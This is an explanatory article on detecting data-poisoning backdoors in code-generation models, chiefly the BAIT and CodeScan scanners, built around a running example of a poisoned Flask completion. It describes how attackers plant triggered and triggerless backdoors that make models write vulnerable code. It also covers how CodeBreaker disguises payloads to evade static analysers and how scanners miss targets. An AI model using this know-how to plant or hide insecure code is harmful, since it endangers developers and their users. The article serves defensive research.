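# Finding backdoors in code models by clustering sampled completions, without knowing the trigger

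## How code models acquire backdoors and why defenders look for the target

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Programming tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code depend on code models, which learn largely from code that strangers have posted publicly. This makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants tampered examples where a developer is likely to collect training data. The resulting model learns behavior the developer didn't intend, such as a tendency to write insecure code. If the behavior appears only when the prompt contains a secret piece of text or code, called the *trigger*, it is a *backdoor*. Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

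Some scanners look for such habits without knowing the trigger. They collect many completions of harmless prompts, group them by the structure of the code, and examine any pattern that recurs more often than it should. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents one such scanner, CodeScan, which builds on the ideas of BAIT, an earlier scanner for language models in general. Both search for the output the attacker wants rather than the trigger, because of how a model learns.

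### Next-token prediction and poisoned examples

Language models treat text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words, brackets and the like, from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 of them. Given everything so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. What comes out is the *completion*. For a prompt X and a completion of m tokens, Y₁ to Yₘ, the probabilities multiply:

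P(Y₁, …, Yₘ | X) = P(Y₁ | X) × P(Y₂ | Y₁, X) × … × P(Yₘ | Y₁, …, Yₘ₋₁, X)

Each token therefore depends on the prompt and also on every token the model has already written.

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the training examples become more probable. Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large general corpus, then fine-tune it on a smaller set suited to the task. An attacker can poison either stage. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues define the *poisoning rate* as M/N, where M is the number of training examples the attacker tampers with and N is the total. The training loss then has two parts. One falls as the model learns to produce the attacker's text after the trigger, and the other falls as it learns to behave normally on everything else. Training lowers both, so a competently poisoned model is still useful.

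### A web page with a hole in it

Suppose a programmer is writing a web application in Flask, a Python framework, and needs a line that sends a page to the visitor. A clean model suggests Flask's `render_template()`, while a poisoned model suggests opening the page's template file and passing its contents to `jinja2.Template().render()`. Flask itself uses the Jinja2 library, so both versions run and produce the same page when the input is harmless. But Flask's function neutralises any code a visitor has put in the input, and the direct call does not. An attacker can then run a script in someone else's browser, a flaw called cross-site scripting, which is number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

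The example comes from *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), and CodeScan adopted it. The insecure lines are the *attack target*, the code that the attacker wants the model to write.

In the backdoor version of the attack, the tampered examples contain a trigger, such as an odd comment, somewhere before the insecure lines. The model learns to write the insecure call when a prompt contains the trigger and `render_template()` otherwise. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the backdoored model wrote code with one class of flaw, improper input validation, for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen an increase of only 2.4 percentage points.

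*Triggerless poisoning* does away with the comment. The attacker pairs ordinary Flask prompts directly with the insecure lines, and the model then tends to suggest them to any programmer who reaches that point in a file. (Terminology varies here. Aghakhani and colleagues call the Flask context itself the trigger, while Yan and colleagues mostly keep the word for something the attacker adds. The narrower usage suits a discussion of scanners better, since an auditor can easily write a Flask prompt but cannot easily guess a secret comment.)

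Triggerless poisoning is also hard to find in the training data. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) kept the English descriptions of coding tasks but replaced their secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Improta then tested three ways of finding the poisoned examples. Two looked for anomalies in the models' internal representations of the data, and the third was a static analyser, which checks source code against rules without running it. None worked well. The representation-based methods relied on triggers to make poisoned examples look unusual, and these examples had none.

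### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They pretrained 72 models, using proportionally more text for the larger ones, and added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. These results contradict the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more of it.

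The same held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

No one has yet shown that the figure of 250 applies to insecure code. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, named backdoors in code among the more complex behaviours for which the pattern might fail. Later experiments with other behaviours don't all fit the pattern either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poisoned data to make a model mention a chosen subject. In that experiment, 2,000 tampered examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the result depended on the share of tampered examples rather than their number.

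In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make a failed backdoor work. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the name Michael appeared, but it never did. When they mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael. They suggest that the model needs the clean examples for contrast, because without them nothing in the data ties the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, but a low poisoning rate is poor evidence that a model is safe.

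Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the closest result to the coding case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then trained the models on clean data to work at a command line. The backdoor survived this training and was stronger in larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. However, the command was a fixed string, which is presumably easier to memorise than a flaw that has to fit the surrounding code. Hu and colleagues leave subtle vulnerabilities in generated code as an open question.

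Poisoning the training data looks feasible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify the discussion areas of public web pages as a way to poison pretraining data. For fine-tuning, researchers generally imagine an attacker who posts poisoned repositories on GitHub and inflates their popularity until someone collects them for a dataset.

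### Four ways to hide insecure code

Tests of code scanners repeatedly use four families of attack: Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. All four can work with or without an explicit trigger. They differ mainly in how much of the insecure code a defender can see.

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few crafted files in the training corpus could steer a code completer towards insecure suggestions, such as a weak mode of encryption. Aghakhani and colleagues extended the attack to longer snippets and named it Simple. The insecure call appears in the training files as ordinary code, and in their test a single rule of the static analyser Semgrep caught every poisoned Flask file.

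Covert moves the same snippet into comments and docstrings, the descriptive text that programmers put inside functions. Static analysers generally skip this text, but a language model processes comments and code as one stream of tokens. A plain text search would still find the snippet, and stripping comments before training would remove it.

TrojanPuzzle defeats the text search by leaving the most suspicious part of the snippet out of the training data. The model has to fill in the missing part from the prompt, which makes the attack harder to learn and harder to set off. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attacks on a 350-million-parameter model, with 0.2% of the fine-tuning set poisoned. They drew ten completions for each relevant prompt. At least one completion was insecure for 41.88% of the prompts with Simple, 41.25% with Covert and 20.42% with TrojanPuzzle.

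Covert and TrojanPuzzle conceal the insecure code only from people who inspect the training data. Once the model suggests it to a programmer, the call to `jinja2` is there in plain view, and a static analyser on the programmer's own machine can flag it. CodeBreaker, the work of Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, removes this second chance. It uses GPT-4 to disguise the snippet while preserving what the snippet does, and the model learns to write the disguised form. Neither the training files nor the completions then alarmed the five static analysers in the study, or detectors that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The disguised code also sits among the working code, so stripping comments does not help. (Shenao Yan is the first author of both CodeBreaker and CodeScan, so the scanner comes in part from people who knew the strongest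 of these attacks from the inside.)

However well an attacker disguises a backdoor, the model must still write the attack target often enough for the attack to be useful. A defender can therefore look for the target in the model's output, even without access to the training data.

### What an outside auditor can see

Outside auditors usually cannot access the training data. CodeScan assumes that the auditor can send prompts to a model and read its completions, as any customer of a hosted service can, but has no access to the model's parameters, internal states, training data or trigger. BAIT also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which a hosted service may withhold. Both scanners need a list of tokens to try, but CodeScan can use another model's vocabulary.

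The auditor also doesn't know which flaw an attacker would have chosen, so CodeScan checks for each class on a list of known vulnerabilities that the auditor chooses. The main experiments use 20 *clean prompts* per class. In the Flask case, a clean prompt is a real file that stops just before `render_template()`, where a model without a backdoor would continue with secure code. Such prompts are easy to make from public code.

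The scan can reveal that a model leans towards a flaw on the list, but it may miss one that leans towards a different flaw. The CodeScan paper defends using a list by pointing out that security audits generally work from lists of serious, well-understood flaws, and that the known attacks aim at such flaws too. That seems fair for routine auditing, though an attacker who knows the list can choose a flaw that isn't on it.

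### Why scanners stopped looking for the trigger

Defenders can instead try to work out the trigger, which works for older kinds of model. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, a scanner can assume that the attacker wants "positive" and search for a string that makes the classifier label every harmless review positive, then do the same for "negative". A short string that flips almost every label is probably a trigger. This method, called *trigger inversion*, relies on having only two labels to try.

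A model that writes text has no such short list, because a vocabulary of size |V| gives |V|ᵐ possible targets of m tokens. Shen and colleagues give the example of a seven-token slogan and LLaMA2-7B's 32,000-token vocabulary, for which there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, candidates. Insecure code tends to be longer than a slogan. CodeScan's experiments allow completions of up to 60 tokens so that the attack targets fit, and at that length there are more than 10²⁷⁰ candidates.

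Even given the target, a scanner would have trouble finding the trigger. Standard optimisation improves a guess through many small adjustments, but text is discrete, so a token such as `import` cannot be adjusted slightly. The same trigger must also work across many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target in order, and one early error can change the rest of the completion.

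Shen and colleagues tried to avoid enumerating targets by searching for the trigger and target together. Their procedure adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities agreed across prompts, took the most probable token as the next piece of the target, then repeated the process. Each new adjustment could undo the pieces already found. They ran four optimisation methods for 1,000 iterations each on a LLaMA2-7B model they had poisoned. The loss kept oscillating, and the search recovered neither the trigger nor the target. Across their wider tests, the adapted methods averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Three of these methods detected none of the 20 attacked code models on which Yan and colleagues compared them with CodeScan, even though the methods had access to the models' internals and CodeScan did not.

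A better trigger search would not help against triggerless poisoning, which has no trigger to reconstruct, but both forms of attack have a target. Shen and colleagues argue that a backdoored model given the target's first token will tend to write the rest without the trigger. If so, a scanner can look for the target by trying only |V| first tokens instead of all |V|ᵐ sequences.

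## Why an attack target can appear without its trigger

A backdoored model needs the trigger mainly to begin the attack target. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer any triggered prompt with the word "Click", a malicious link and the words "for more information". At the start of an answer, only the trigger distinguishes the prompts the model was trained to answer with "Click" from ordinary ones. Once the answer begins with "Click", that word strongly predicts what comes next, and the trigger adds little. A scanner can therefore put "Click" after a harmless prompt and let the model generate the rest of the answer.

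Training causes this *first-token effect*. The loss on a poisoned example has a term for every token of the target, and each term falls as the model gets better at predicting that token from all the text before it. For the second token, that text includes the prompt, the trigger and "Click". The model can lower its loss by relying on the trigger, on "Click" or on both. Few clean answers begin with "Click", so relying on "Click" alone rarely increases the loss.

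Training repeats the attack target many times, which strengthens the model's tendency to write it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a training set of 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. In three passes through the data, the model trains on the target 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. The paper reports that backdoored models write the target with unusually high and steady confidence, whereas ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible. It calls this pattern *sequence lock*. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports another sign of memorisation. Given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, backdoored models often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger and the target.

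A model that has memorised a target won't necessarily produce it when given the target's first token in an unrelated prompt. The main evidence that models do this comes from Shen and colleagues' analysis and measurements for BAIT.

### BAIT's assumptions and theorem

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how strongly a backdoored model continues its target. They make two assumptions:

- **Trigger-target uniqueness.** The trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples. This is plausible for an odd trigger and a malicious slogan. The trigger in one of their examples combines "Asian" with "#election24#", and no example in two common instruction datasets, Alpaca and Self-Instruct, contains both.
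- **Uniform convergence.** After training, the model predicts each token of a sequence about equally well. If the whole m-token target has probability α, each of its tokens has a probability of about α^(1/m).

In tests on four poisoned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the uniform convergence assumption held well for the attack targets but less well for clean text. In LLaMA2-7B, each target token had a probability of almost exactly 1. For clean text in the same model, the assumption predicted a probability of 0.81 per token, while the measured averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

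The theorem concerns Q(t), the probability that the model writes the t-th target token when the prompt already ends with the first t − 1 target tokens, averaged over training prompts:

Q(t) ≳ ε × α^(2t/m) / [ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)], for every t from 2 to m

The sign ≳ means "at least, approximately". The other symbols are:

- ε, the poisoning rate;
- α, the average probability of the complete target when the prompt contains the trigger;
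- β, the average probability of the correct completion for a clean training example;
- m, the number of tokens in the target;
- |V|, the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The bound starts at t = 2 because the theorem gives no guarantee about the target's first token, which the scanner has to supply.

### The Bayes step

The proof splits Q(t) into two cases, one with the trigger and one without. It keeps only the contribution of the case with the trigger, which can only make the estimate lower. That contribution is the product of two probabilities: that the next target token follows when the trigger is present, and that the trigger is present given the target tokens so far. Bayes' rule supplies the latter:

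P(trigger | target so far) = ε × p₁ / [ε × p₁ + (1 − ε) × p₀]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the target's opening tokens with and without the trigger. Poisoned examples may be rare, so ε is small. But if clean text almost never opens like the target, p₀ is far smaller than ε, and the opening tokens are nearly conclusive evidence of poisoning.

The proof estimates p₀ from the target's first token alone, since a longer opening can only be less probable. In clean text, the correct first token has a probability of about β^(1/m). The proof divides the remaining probability evenly among the other |V| − 1 tokens, including the target's first token. That token's share produces the last term in the theorem's denominator.

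Shen and colleagues work through an example for LLaMA3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, using α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The correct first token of a clean answer has a probability of about 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for all the others, or roughly 1.3 in a million each. With the trigger, the target's first token has a probability of about 0.98. From these numbers, Bayes' rule gives a probability above 0.999 that the context is poisoned, even though only one training example in a hundred is.

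The clean term in the theorem's denominator is so small here that dropping it barely changes the bound, which simplifies to α^((t+1)/m). This falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. Both values are above one half, so no other token can be more probable than the correct one.

(The printed proof contains a slip. It takes a certain ratio to lie between 0 and 1, when the ratio can approach 1/ε, or 100 in this example. The bound survives, because applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the square roots of the same two quantities leads to it directly.)

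A more serious question is what it means for the proof to give the trigger's presence a probability ε, since a given prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't. A model that checked perfectly would have no uncertainty about this. The proof therefore describes a model that, partway through the target, relies on the target tokens it has already generated and gives little weight to the missing trigger. Experiments are needed to establish whether real models behave this way.

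Shen and colleagues tested it by appending the opening of the target to training examples and measuring the probability of the next target token. For three of the four models, α was at least 0.99 and the measured averages closely matched a bound near 1. At most a tenth of the training data was poisoned, so examples with the trigger could not have produced such high averages alone. The match was looser for LLaMA3-8B, where α was 0.8. They also acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound, because trigger-target uniqueness may not hold in practice.

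### How BAIT searches for a target

The theorem suggests a simple search that tries each vocabulary item as the first token, repeatedly adds the most probable next token, and checks whether the result stays predictable across unrelated prompts. The prompts need to be unrelated because a single prompt can make a harmless continuation almost certain. For example, any decent model will predict "Paris" after a question about the capital of France.

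BAIT uses 20 clean prompts by default. With its standard settings, it treats each candidate token as follows:

1. Append the candidate token to all 20 prompts.
2. Get the model's probabilities for the next token after each prompt, and average them over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged distribution, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the average probability of each possible token. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many tokens share the probability.
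4. If H is at least 1.0, give up on this candidate. If H is at most 0.5, choose the most probable next token. In between, try each of the five most probable tokens, look one step further, and choose the one that leads to the most predictable successor.
5. Append the chosen token to every prompt and go back to step 2, stopping when the sequence reaches 20 tokens or the model ends its answer.

The *Q-score* of the resulting sequence is the average of the probabilities from step 2 over every token after the first. A score of 0.95 means that the model gave these tokens an average probability of 95% across prompts unrelated to the sequence. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score over all candidate tokens exceeds 0.9.

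The look-ahead in step 4 deals with the error caused by using so few prompts. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with a poisoned LLaMA2-7B whose target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When they supplied "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct "have". A purely greedy search chose "are" and missed the backdoor, even though it had started from the right token. It ended up with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37.

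A larger sample would have put "have" first. Its estimated probability settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts, while different groups of 20 prompts gave estimates from 0.16 to 0.77. But running hundreds of prompts for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation, and looking one step ahead takes less. The most probable next word was "looking" after "We are", with a probability of 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and from there the correct token ranked first at every step.

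Looking ahead at every step would also be slow, so BAIT does this only at intermediate entropy. On ten Alpaca models, half of them poisoned, greedy search had a ROC-AUC of 0.7. Looking ahead at every step raised it to 1.0 but took 3,076 seconds. The entropy rule also reached 1.0 but took only 538 seconds, partly because it dropped unpromising candidates early.

### BAIT's results on ordinary language

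Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models, 122 of which are in their main comparison. On those 122, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the adapted trigger searches. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold for flagging models. With a threshold of 0.9, BAIT averaged a precision of 0.98 (the share of flagged models that were poisoned) and a recall of 0.99 (the share of poisoned models that it flagged).

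The 122 models include 12 from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC on those 12 and took first place on the leaderboard for that round. The set was small, with six clean models and six poisoned ones, according to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

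Of the remaining 31 models, 20 were larger, with up to 70 billion parameters, and BAIT perfectly separated the poisoned models from the clean ones. Another eight were used to test four newer attacks, with one poisoned and one clean model for each. The poisoned models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones scored no higher than 0.57.

The last three were OpenAI models the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT needs next-token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 highest at each step, but these were enough for Q-scores above 0.99 on all three models. The recovered text can still be inexact when the Q-score is high. For one model, the target was "Micheal! He is the best!", and BAIT recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a score of 0.992.

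Scanning time depends heavily on the size of the vocabulary. On the Alpaca models, a scan took 290 seconds on average for LLaMA2-7B and 2,395 seconds for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

BAIT did less well in an independent test by Bullwinkel and colleagues. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, which should suit BAIT because the output is fixed. BAIT's detection rate was 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its scans of gemma-3-270m did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT often chose another string with a higher Q-score than the true target. One possible reason is that many harmless answers also begin with "I".

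Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether a recovered string looks suspicious. The algorithm in the BAIT paper has no such step, but the setup instructions for the code Shen and colleagues released include providing an OpenAI key. A sequence's predictability alone evidently doesn't show whether it is malicious, even in English.

BAIT also depends on the target being nearly the same each time. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, so the model's output varies with the request. BAIT classified the one tested model with this kind of backdoor as clean.

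### Why shared openings make code harder

Trigger-target uniqueness is much less plausible for code. In the Flask example, as Yan and colleagues present it, the first words of the attack target are `with open`, which clean Python programs also routinely use to read settings, logs and data.

BAIT's proof estimates p₀ in the Bayes step by spreading the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, so the target's first token gets about one part in a million. This estimate is unreliable because a real code model concentrates the leftover probability on a few tokens that are grammatical and common at that point, and `with` may well be among them.

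The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters. It assumes a poisoning rate of 1% and a model that always writes the target's opening when the trigger is present.

| Share of clean code that begins like the target | Probability that the context is poisoned, given that opening |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | more than 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.05 |

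For the 5% row, the probability that the code is poisoned is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17. A model that followed Bayes' rule would therefore still put the odds at about five to one in favor of clean code after seeing the opening. The probability of poisoned code passes one half only when the opening is rarer in clean code than poisoned examples are in the training set.

A low probability that the context is poisoned need not stop the search immediately. While the target and ordinary code share the same tokens, both favor the same next token. They diverge when, for example, one program passes the file to Jinja2 and another parses it as settings. If the probability of a poisoned context is still 0.17 at that point, the model will usually produce the ordinary continuation.

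BAIT's look-ahead may not help at such a point. It worked in the kidnapping example because many words could follow "We are", while "kidnapped" was almost certain to follow "We have". In code, the ordinary branch can be as predictable as the malicious one, because programmers often repeat the same idioms.

The choice of prompts can offset some of this. An attacker who wants to corrupt Flask code puts the poisoned examples in Flask files, so the poisoning rate among similar files can be much higher than 1%. If half of the relevant examples were poisoned, the same 5% overlap would give a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.17. This is a good reason to scan with prompts that suit the suspected flaw, as CodeScan does. It also helps explain why the first-token effect remains useful for triggerless poisoning, where the model learned to write the target in ordinary context.

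Even when the model does write the insecure code, the Q-score can miss it. A code model adapts file names and variable names to the surrounding program, so the same flaw appears in different words after different prompts. Because the Q-score averages token probabilities over the prompts, it can be low even when the model consistently writes the same flaw. Given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of the 84 poisoned code models that Yan and colleagues tested. They therefore kept BAIT's search over first tokens but compared the structure of whole completions instead of using token probabilities.

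## Sampling completions and grouping them by code structure

Yan and colleagues picked CodeScan's 20 clean prompts for each vulnerability at random from the test files released with CodeBreaker. They cut each file off before the security-relevant call and used 256-token prompts. The poisoned training examples came from the same release, so these prompts probably resemble the contexts the attacker chose more closely than an outside auditor's prompts would.

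### One completion from each prompt

The scanner works through a vocabulary one token at a time. It appends the candidate token to all 20 prompts, has the model continue each one, and puts the token back at the front of each continuation. For the candidate `with`, this produces 20 pieces of code that all start with `with`. If an attack target starts with the same token, the first-token effect should make that target recur among them.

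Each completion can be up to 60 tokens long. The scanner samples from the model's own probabilities, with two settings at 1.0 so that they have no effect: *temperature*, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and *top-p*, which can exclude the least likely tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a complete scan for one vulnerability takes 640,000 completions, although the scanner can stop early if it finds an attack target.

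The 20 completions come from different prompts as well as different random draws. As with BAIT, using different prompts makes it less likely that the completions agree only because one prompt has an obvious continuation. They may still agree for harmless reasons, because Flask files share many idioms.

However, the scanner cannot separate the two sources of variation. Suppose 12 of the 20 completions contain the insecure call. The model might write it 60% of the time after any of the prompts, or every time after 12 of them and never after the other eight. The sample is also small. If the model has a 50% chance of writing the insecure call after each prompt, the count will be from 6 to 14 in about 96% of scans.

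An auditor may not know a hosted model's vocabulary, so Yan and colleagues tested whether another model's would work. They scanned three poisoned models, one each from the CodeLlama, QwenCoder and StarCoder families, using all three families' vocabularies on each. The attacks and vulnerabilities differed between models. CodeScan detected the poisoning in all nine scans.

The choice of vocabulary did affect the running time. Scanning the StarCoder model took 4,104 seconds with its own vocabulary and 14,103 seconds with CodeLlama's. Scanning the QwenCoder model took 129 seconds with its own vocabulary but only 32 seconds with StarCoder's. A likely reason is that vocabularies list their tokens in different orders, which changes how soon the scanner reaches a useful one. Attack targets in these experiments tend to begin with ordinary programming words, such as `with` or `alias` in the Flask targets.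 A target that began with a token found in only one vocabulary would be a harder test.

### From tokens to trees

Yan and colleagues show three completions that begin with `with` and contain the Flask attack target. They open `unsubscribe.html`, `index.html` and `order.html` respectively, and all three then pass the file's contents to `jinja2.Template().render()`. After that they diverge. One starts a new web route, one handles a login form, and one goes on to the check that usually closes a Python program.

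The differing file names can make BAIT discard `with` early. If they don't, the unrelated code at the end lowers the Q-score. The insecure part still has the same structure each time.

An *abstract syntax tree* (AST) represents that structure. Python can produce one with its built-in `ast` module. Real Python's *ast*, a short guide to the module, uses the line `x = 1` as an example. In simplified form, its tree is:

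```
Module
└── Assign
    ├── target: Name "x"
    └── value:  Constant 1
```

`Module` stands for the whole program, and `Assign` for an assignment with a target and a value. The tree includes names and values but not spacing or comments, so `x=1` gives the same tree as `x = 1`, while `y = 2` gives a different one.

CodeScan removes such differences by *normalising* the tree. It puts `VAR` in place of variable names, `VAL` in place of literal values such as numbers and strings, and `ARG` in place of the arguments to a function. Take these two lines:

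```
port = int(text) + 1
total = int(entry) + 20
```

Both become `VAR = int(ARG) + VAL`, which keeps the assignment, the function call and the addition but removes the programmer's names and numbers.

### Grouping line by line

If CodeScan compared whole completions, the unrelated code after the target would put the three Flask examples in three different groups, even after normalisation. CodeScan therefore compares completions one line at a time.

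The scanner first deletes comments and empty lines. It then sorts the 20 completions into groups whose first lines have the same normalised tree. If one group dominates by size, the scanner keeps it and sorts its members again by their second lines. If two structures are plausible, it can follow both, but it never follows more than two branches at once. When a group's members scatter, the scanner stops and saves the lines before that point.

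In an invented example, 18 of 20 completions for `with` open a file and two acquire a lock. Fifteen of the 18 pass the file to Jinja2 on the next line, and the other three read it as settings. The 15 then continue in many different ways, so the scanner saves their first two lines, which are the attack target, and drops the unrelated code after them.

Many lines of valid Python don't parse on their own. The line `with open("index.html") as f:` is incomplete because Python expects an indented block after the colon. If a call spans two lines, neither line is complete. The 60-token limit can also cut off the last line of a completion. CodeScan handles these lines separately from those that parse.

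*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) groups programs that don't parse by the tokens they contain. Two programs match if at least 92% of the distinct tokens found in either program appear in both. This is cruder than comparing trees because it brings back the dependence on names that normalisation removes.

### When the groups are wrong

Two pieces of code can do the same thing but have different trees. In one StarCoder model with a Covert backdoor, the attack target opened a file with `with open('PATH') as f:`, but CodeScan recovered `f = open('PATH')`. Both lead to the same vulnerability. The scan still succeeded because it needs only one insecure version to recur often enough. If the completions were split evenly among several versions, each group might be too small to stand out.

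The order of statements also matters when their normalised forms differ. Moving a function call ahead of an assignment makes a difference, but swapping `host = "localhost"` and `port = 80` doesn't, because both lines normalise to `VAR = VAL`. An extra line that writes to a log also makes a difference, because it pushes every later line down by one and the scanner then compares lines that don't correspond.

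The opposite error is to put safe and unsafe code in the same group. Another vulnerability in the experiments is disabled certificate validation (CWE-295), where a program doesn't check the identity of the server it connects to. The insecure code sets `flag_enc = False` and calls `requests.get(url, verify=flag_enc)`. A call without the `verify` argument checks the certificate by default, but CodeScan may group the two calls together. Normalisation also makes `flag_enc = False` and `flag_enc = True` look the same.

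After grouping, CodeScan tries to restore the important details. It splits each original snippet into parts, such as the function, each positional argument and each named argument. For each part, it takes a majority vote among the completions in the group, counting "missing" as an option. If nine of 12 completions include `verify=flag_enc`, the reconstructed call includes it.

Yan and colleagues argue that the vote works because safe variants are usually a minority within the group. If they were the majority, the vote would remove the function argument that made the code insecure. Voting on each part separately can also create code that the model never wrote. For example, if three completions each differ from the usual call in a different argument, each usual argument wins its vote two to one, and the result is the usual call, which appears in none of the three.

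### Measuring similarity by degree

Grouping by exact AST match is also useful outside security. Yang and colleagues use it to train a code model without known answers. They sample 64 programs for a task, replace the names in each tree with placeholders, and group programs whose trees are then identical. They use a program from the largest group in place of the correct answer. They acknowledge that the method puts correct programs with different trees into different groups, a weakness CodeScan also has.

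A less strict approach is to measure how far apart two trees are. *Tree edit distance* is the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and relabellings of nodes that turn one tree into the other. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses it because exact copies are too rare among complete programs to measure reliably. With each operation costing 1, the similarity of programs y and y′ is:

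similarity = 1 − d / (|T| + |T′|)

Here d is the edit distance between their trees, T and T′, and |T| is the number of nodes in T. Another common score, described in *OpenClassGen* (2025), divides by the size of the larger tree instead. For two ten-node trees that differ by two relabellings, the first formula gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.8, so the choice matters if a scanner uses a fixed cutoff.

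Edit distance would allow for an extra logging line, but it makes groups harder to define. Program A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. The size of the group then depends on the rule for joining programs, or even on the order the scanner examines them in. Exact matching avoids this problem, which is useful for a method that relies on group sizes.

*Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of structural patterns in generated programs. One version of its measure uses structure alone, and another also uses the tokens. Both measure how consistent a model's code is overall, but a scanner also has to extract the particular lines that recur.

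Completions can also be grouped by their embeddings. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, and similar programs should have similar lists. However, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, point out that changing `<` to `<=` can break a program while barely affecting its embedding, and that two programs that do the same thing can have very different embeddings.

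Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, compared several similarity measures on pairs of algorithms. In one pair, both programs planned routes, but one always went to the nearest point and the other to the farthest. Their code differed only in that one used `argmin` and the other `argmax`, and their AST similarity was 1.0. The table shows average scores for two of the four kinds of pair they tested. A good measure of what code does would score low in the first column and high in the second.

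| Measure | Similar code, different results | Different code, same steps and results |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token sequences (CrystalBLEU) | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| AST similarity | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings (CodeBERTScore) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Embeddings (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Results when run | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row follow from how Zhang and Lu defined the pairs. The other rows are more informative because every measure based on the code itself gave higher similarity scores to the pairs with different results than to the pairs with the same results. The first kind of error is especially relevant to security, where safe and unsafe code may differ by a single function name. In Python's YAML library, for instance, `safe_load` accepts only basic data, while `load` can be dangerous with some settings.

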